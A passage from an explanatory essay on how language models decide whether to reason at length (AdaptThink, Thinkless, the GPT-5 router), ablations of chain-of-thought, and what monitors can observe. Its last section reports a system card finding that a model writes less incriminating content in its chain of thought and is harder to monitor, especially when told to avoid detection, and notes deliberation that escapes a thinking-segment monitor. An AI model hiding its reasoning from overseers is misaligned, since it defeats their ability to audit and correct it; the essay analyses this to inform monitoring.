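These rewards resemble the cost-benefit account of planning in people, but the algorithm does the weighing during training, when researchers know the right answers and it can compare how often each mode succeeds. In use, the model reads the problem and produces a first token. The method doesn't require it to predict how either mode would turn out, so the decision to deliberate may itself be a heuristic. This fits Kool and colleagues' suggestion that the brain's arbiter works like a habit.

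The part of the GPT-5 system that makes the choice is easy to identify. In AdaptThink and Thinkless, the choice appears at the first token, but any layer can contribute to that token's score. A network could use something like the value neurons described earlier to judge difficulty. Both research teams measured behaviour, so their results don't show whether their models contain a small set of units that acts as an arbiter.

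The reasons to limit thinking also come from outside the network. A person who plans uses their own effort and time. In the two research methods, researchers chose δ and γ. In a commercial product, the company pays for the computation and the user waits for the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* links the router's removal to users' expectation that faster is better, while Gizmodo's headline points to the company's costs. Neither concern is about how much an individual user would lose from a wrong answer.

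AdaptThink and Thinkless give the same reward for every correct answer in a given mode, so they teach a model to recognise problems where thinking helps, but not problems where a mistake would be especially harmful. High stakes therefore need not lead the model to think more, although they can in people. A developer could change this by weighting the rewards according to the stakes. ChatGPT's remaining automatic switch for safety may serve a similar purpose, but its designers chose the rule for when to switch.

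### Does the reasoning determine the answer?

A model that chooses to think at length might still give an answer that doesn't depend on what it has written. The table's "never thinks" column reports a simple ablation in which Zhang and colleagues closed the thinking segment before the model could write in it. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on GSM8K, 9.6 on MATH500 and 29.3 on AIME.

The model did not need to reason through many easy problems. On the first three of MATH500's five difficulty levels, it did about as well without thinking, and on the easiest level it did slightly better. Even across the first four levels, thinking improved the success rate on fewer than half of the problems. In one GSM8K problem, a car passes another and drives 10 miles per hour faster, and the task is to find how far apart they are after two hours. The original model wrote more than 2,600 tokens of thought before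 it answered 20 miles. On problems like this, the model may have settled on its answer before it started thinking.

That explanation fails for most of the model's successes on AIME. The model solved 53.5 per cent of problems with thinking and 24.2 per cent without, so at least 55 per cent of its successes with thinking depended on the thinking segment. This does not show that the content of the reasoning mattered, because each extra token also gives the model another pass through its layers, and it might use those passes as the Sokoban network uses its pauses.

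The ablation is also incomplete, because with thinking skipped the model still wrote an average of 1,929 tokens on AIME problems, enough to work through the steps in the solution itself. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this in six newer models in *Thinking Inertia*. They used another language model to check whether the text before an answer contained an inference, such as a calculation or a deduction, and its judgements matched those of human readers 98.8 per cent of the time on average. With its thinking mode disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote an inference in 99.9 per cent of its answers to open-ended questions.

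Lei and colleagues then strictly instructed the models to write only the answer. On open-ended questions, the five models whose thinking could be fully disabled obeyed about 40 per cent of the time, and their average accuracy fell by about 15 points. If the whole loss came from the answers that obeyed, accuracy on those answers fell by about 37 points. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Rewriting the open-ended questions to include possible answers also helped models reply with the answer alone, so the difference between formats is not only due to open-ended questions being harder.

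Results from smaller models are less reassuring. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, skipping the thinking segment lowered the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy from 63.4 to 51.2 per cent, and the 1.5-billion-weight model's from 35.7 to 20.6. Guessing among four options would score 25 per cent, so the smaller model probably failed to give a usable answer to some questions. Zhang and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, whereas the later study gave its strict instructions to models whose thinking mode was already off.

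Removal tests show how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning, but not how closely they follow it. Suppose a model answers "20 miles" both with and without thinking. The reasoning may have produced the answer, or the model may have computed 20 at the start and then written an argument for it. To distinguish these cases, researchers could change a step so that the argument leads to 10 and see which answer the model gives. They could also cut the reasoning off at different points and see when the answer stops changing. The first test is the counterpart of Bush and colleagues' edits to the Sokoban network's plan.

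An altered chain of thought would create a conflict similar to the one between "Warsaw" and "London". The model could follow the altered text or give the answer it would have given without the change. The balance between memory and context varies with the model, the wording and the kind of question, so a result from one type of problem may not apply to another.

### Thinking longer about the same goal

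A switch that controls how long a model thinks need not affect which goal it pursues. For example, a hypothetical system picks goal X over goal Y 88 per cent of the time, whether it thinks or not. It achieves the goal it picked 90 per cent of the time with thinking and 40 per cent without. If a router raises the share of requests that get thinking from 10 to 90 per cent, the success rate rises from 45 to 85 per cent, but the system picks X just as often. If X is a bad goal, more thinking makes the system better at achieving it.

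In AdaptThink and Thinkless, the long-thinking mode and the short mode both earn their main reward for the same correct answers. In the brain, by contrast, a shift from habit to planning can change which outcome an animal works towards, as when a rat stops pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

If separate fast and slow models had learned different tendencies, a router choosing between the models would also choose between those tendencies, and so could affect the goal. Using one model at several levels of effort makes this less likely but does not rule it out. In August 2026, OpenAI said it wanted higher effort in ChatGPT to feel like the same model taking more time, without a change of tone or style.

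### What a monitor can and cannot see

An explicit switch gives a monitor the benefit claimed in the steering argument, which is a handover at an identifiable location. In AdaptThink and Thinkless, someone with access to the network could read the probability of each first token, record the choice, or force it either way. A monitor for a router could log which model handled each request. Either record could show, for example, that a system had begun to think at length about requests it used to answer at once.

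The companies that develop these models can monitor the full text of the reasoning, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders see less. Anthropic reports how many tokens Claude spent on thinking, with an optional summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted record of the model's reasoning state and an optional summary.

Even the full chain of thought may be a less reliable guide than it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to avoid detection, and in OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading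 the chain of thought.

Skipping the thinking segment does not reliably stop deliberation either. When the larger AdaptThink model skipped it, 4.2 per cent of its solutions still contained words typical of thinking, such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", compared with 0.9 per cent for the original model when the researchers made it skip thinking on the same problems. A monitor that counted only the thinking segment would miss this, along with most of the inferences that Lei and colleagues found in ordinary answers.

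The switch also does not reveal arbitration within each forward pass. A model that thinks for 10,000 tokens makes 10,000 passes, and in any of them a heuristic could outweigh a better option, as happens in the chess network. A monitor that relied on written reasoning would not detect that network's look-ahead.
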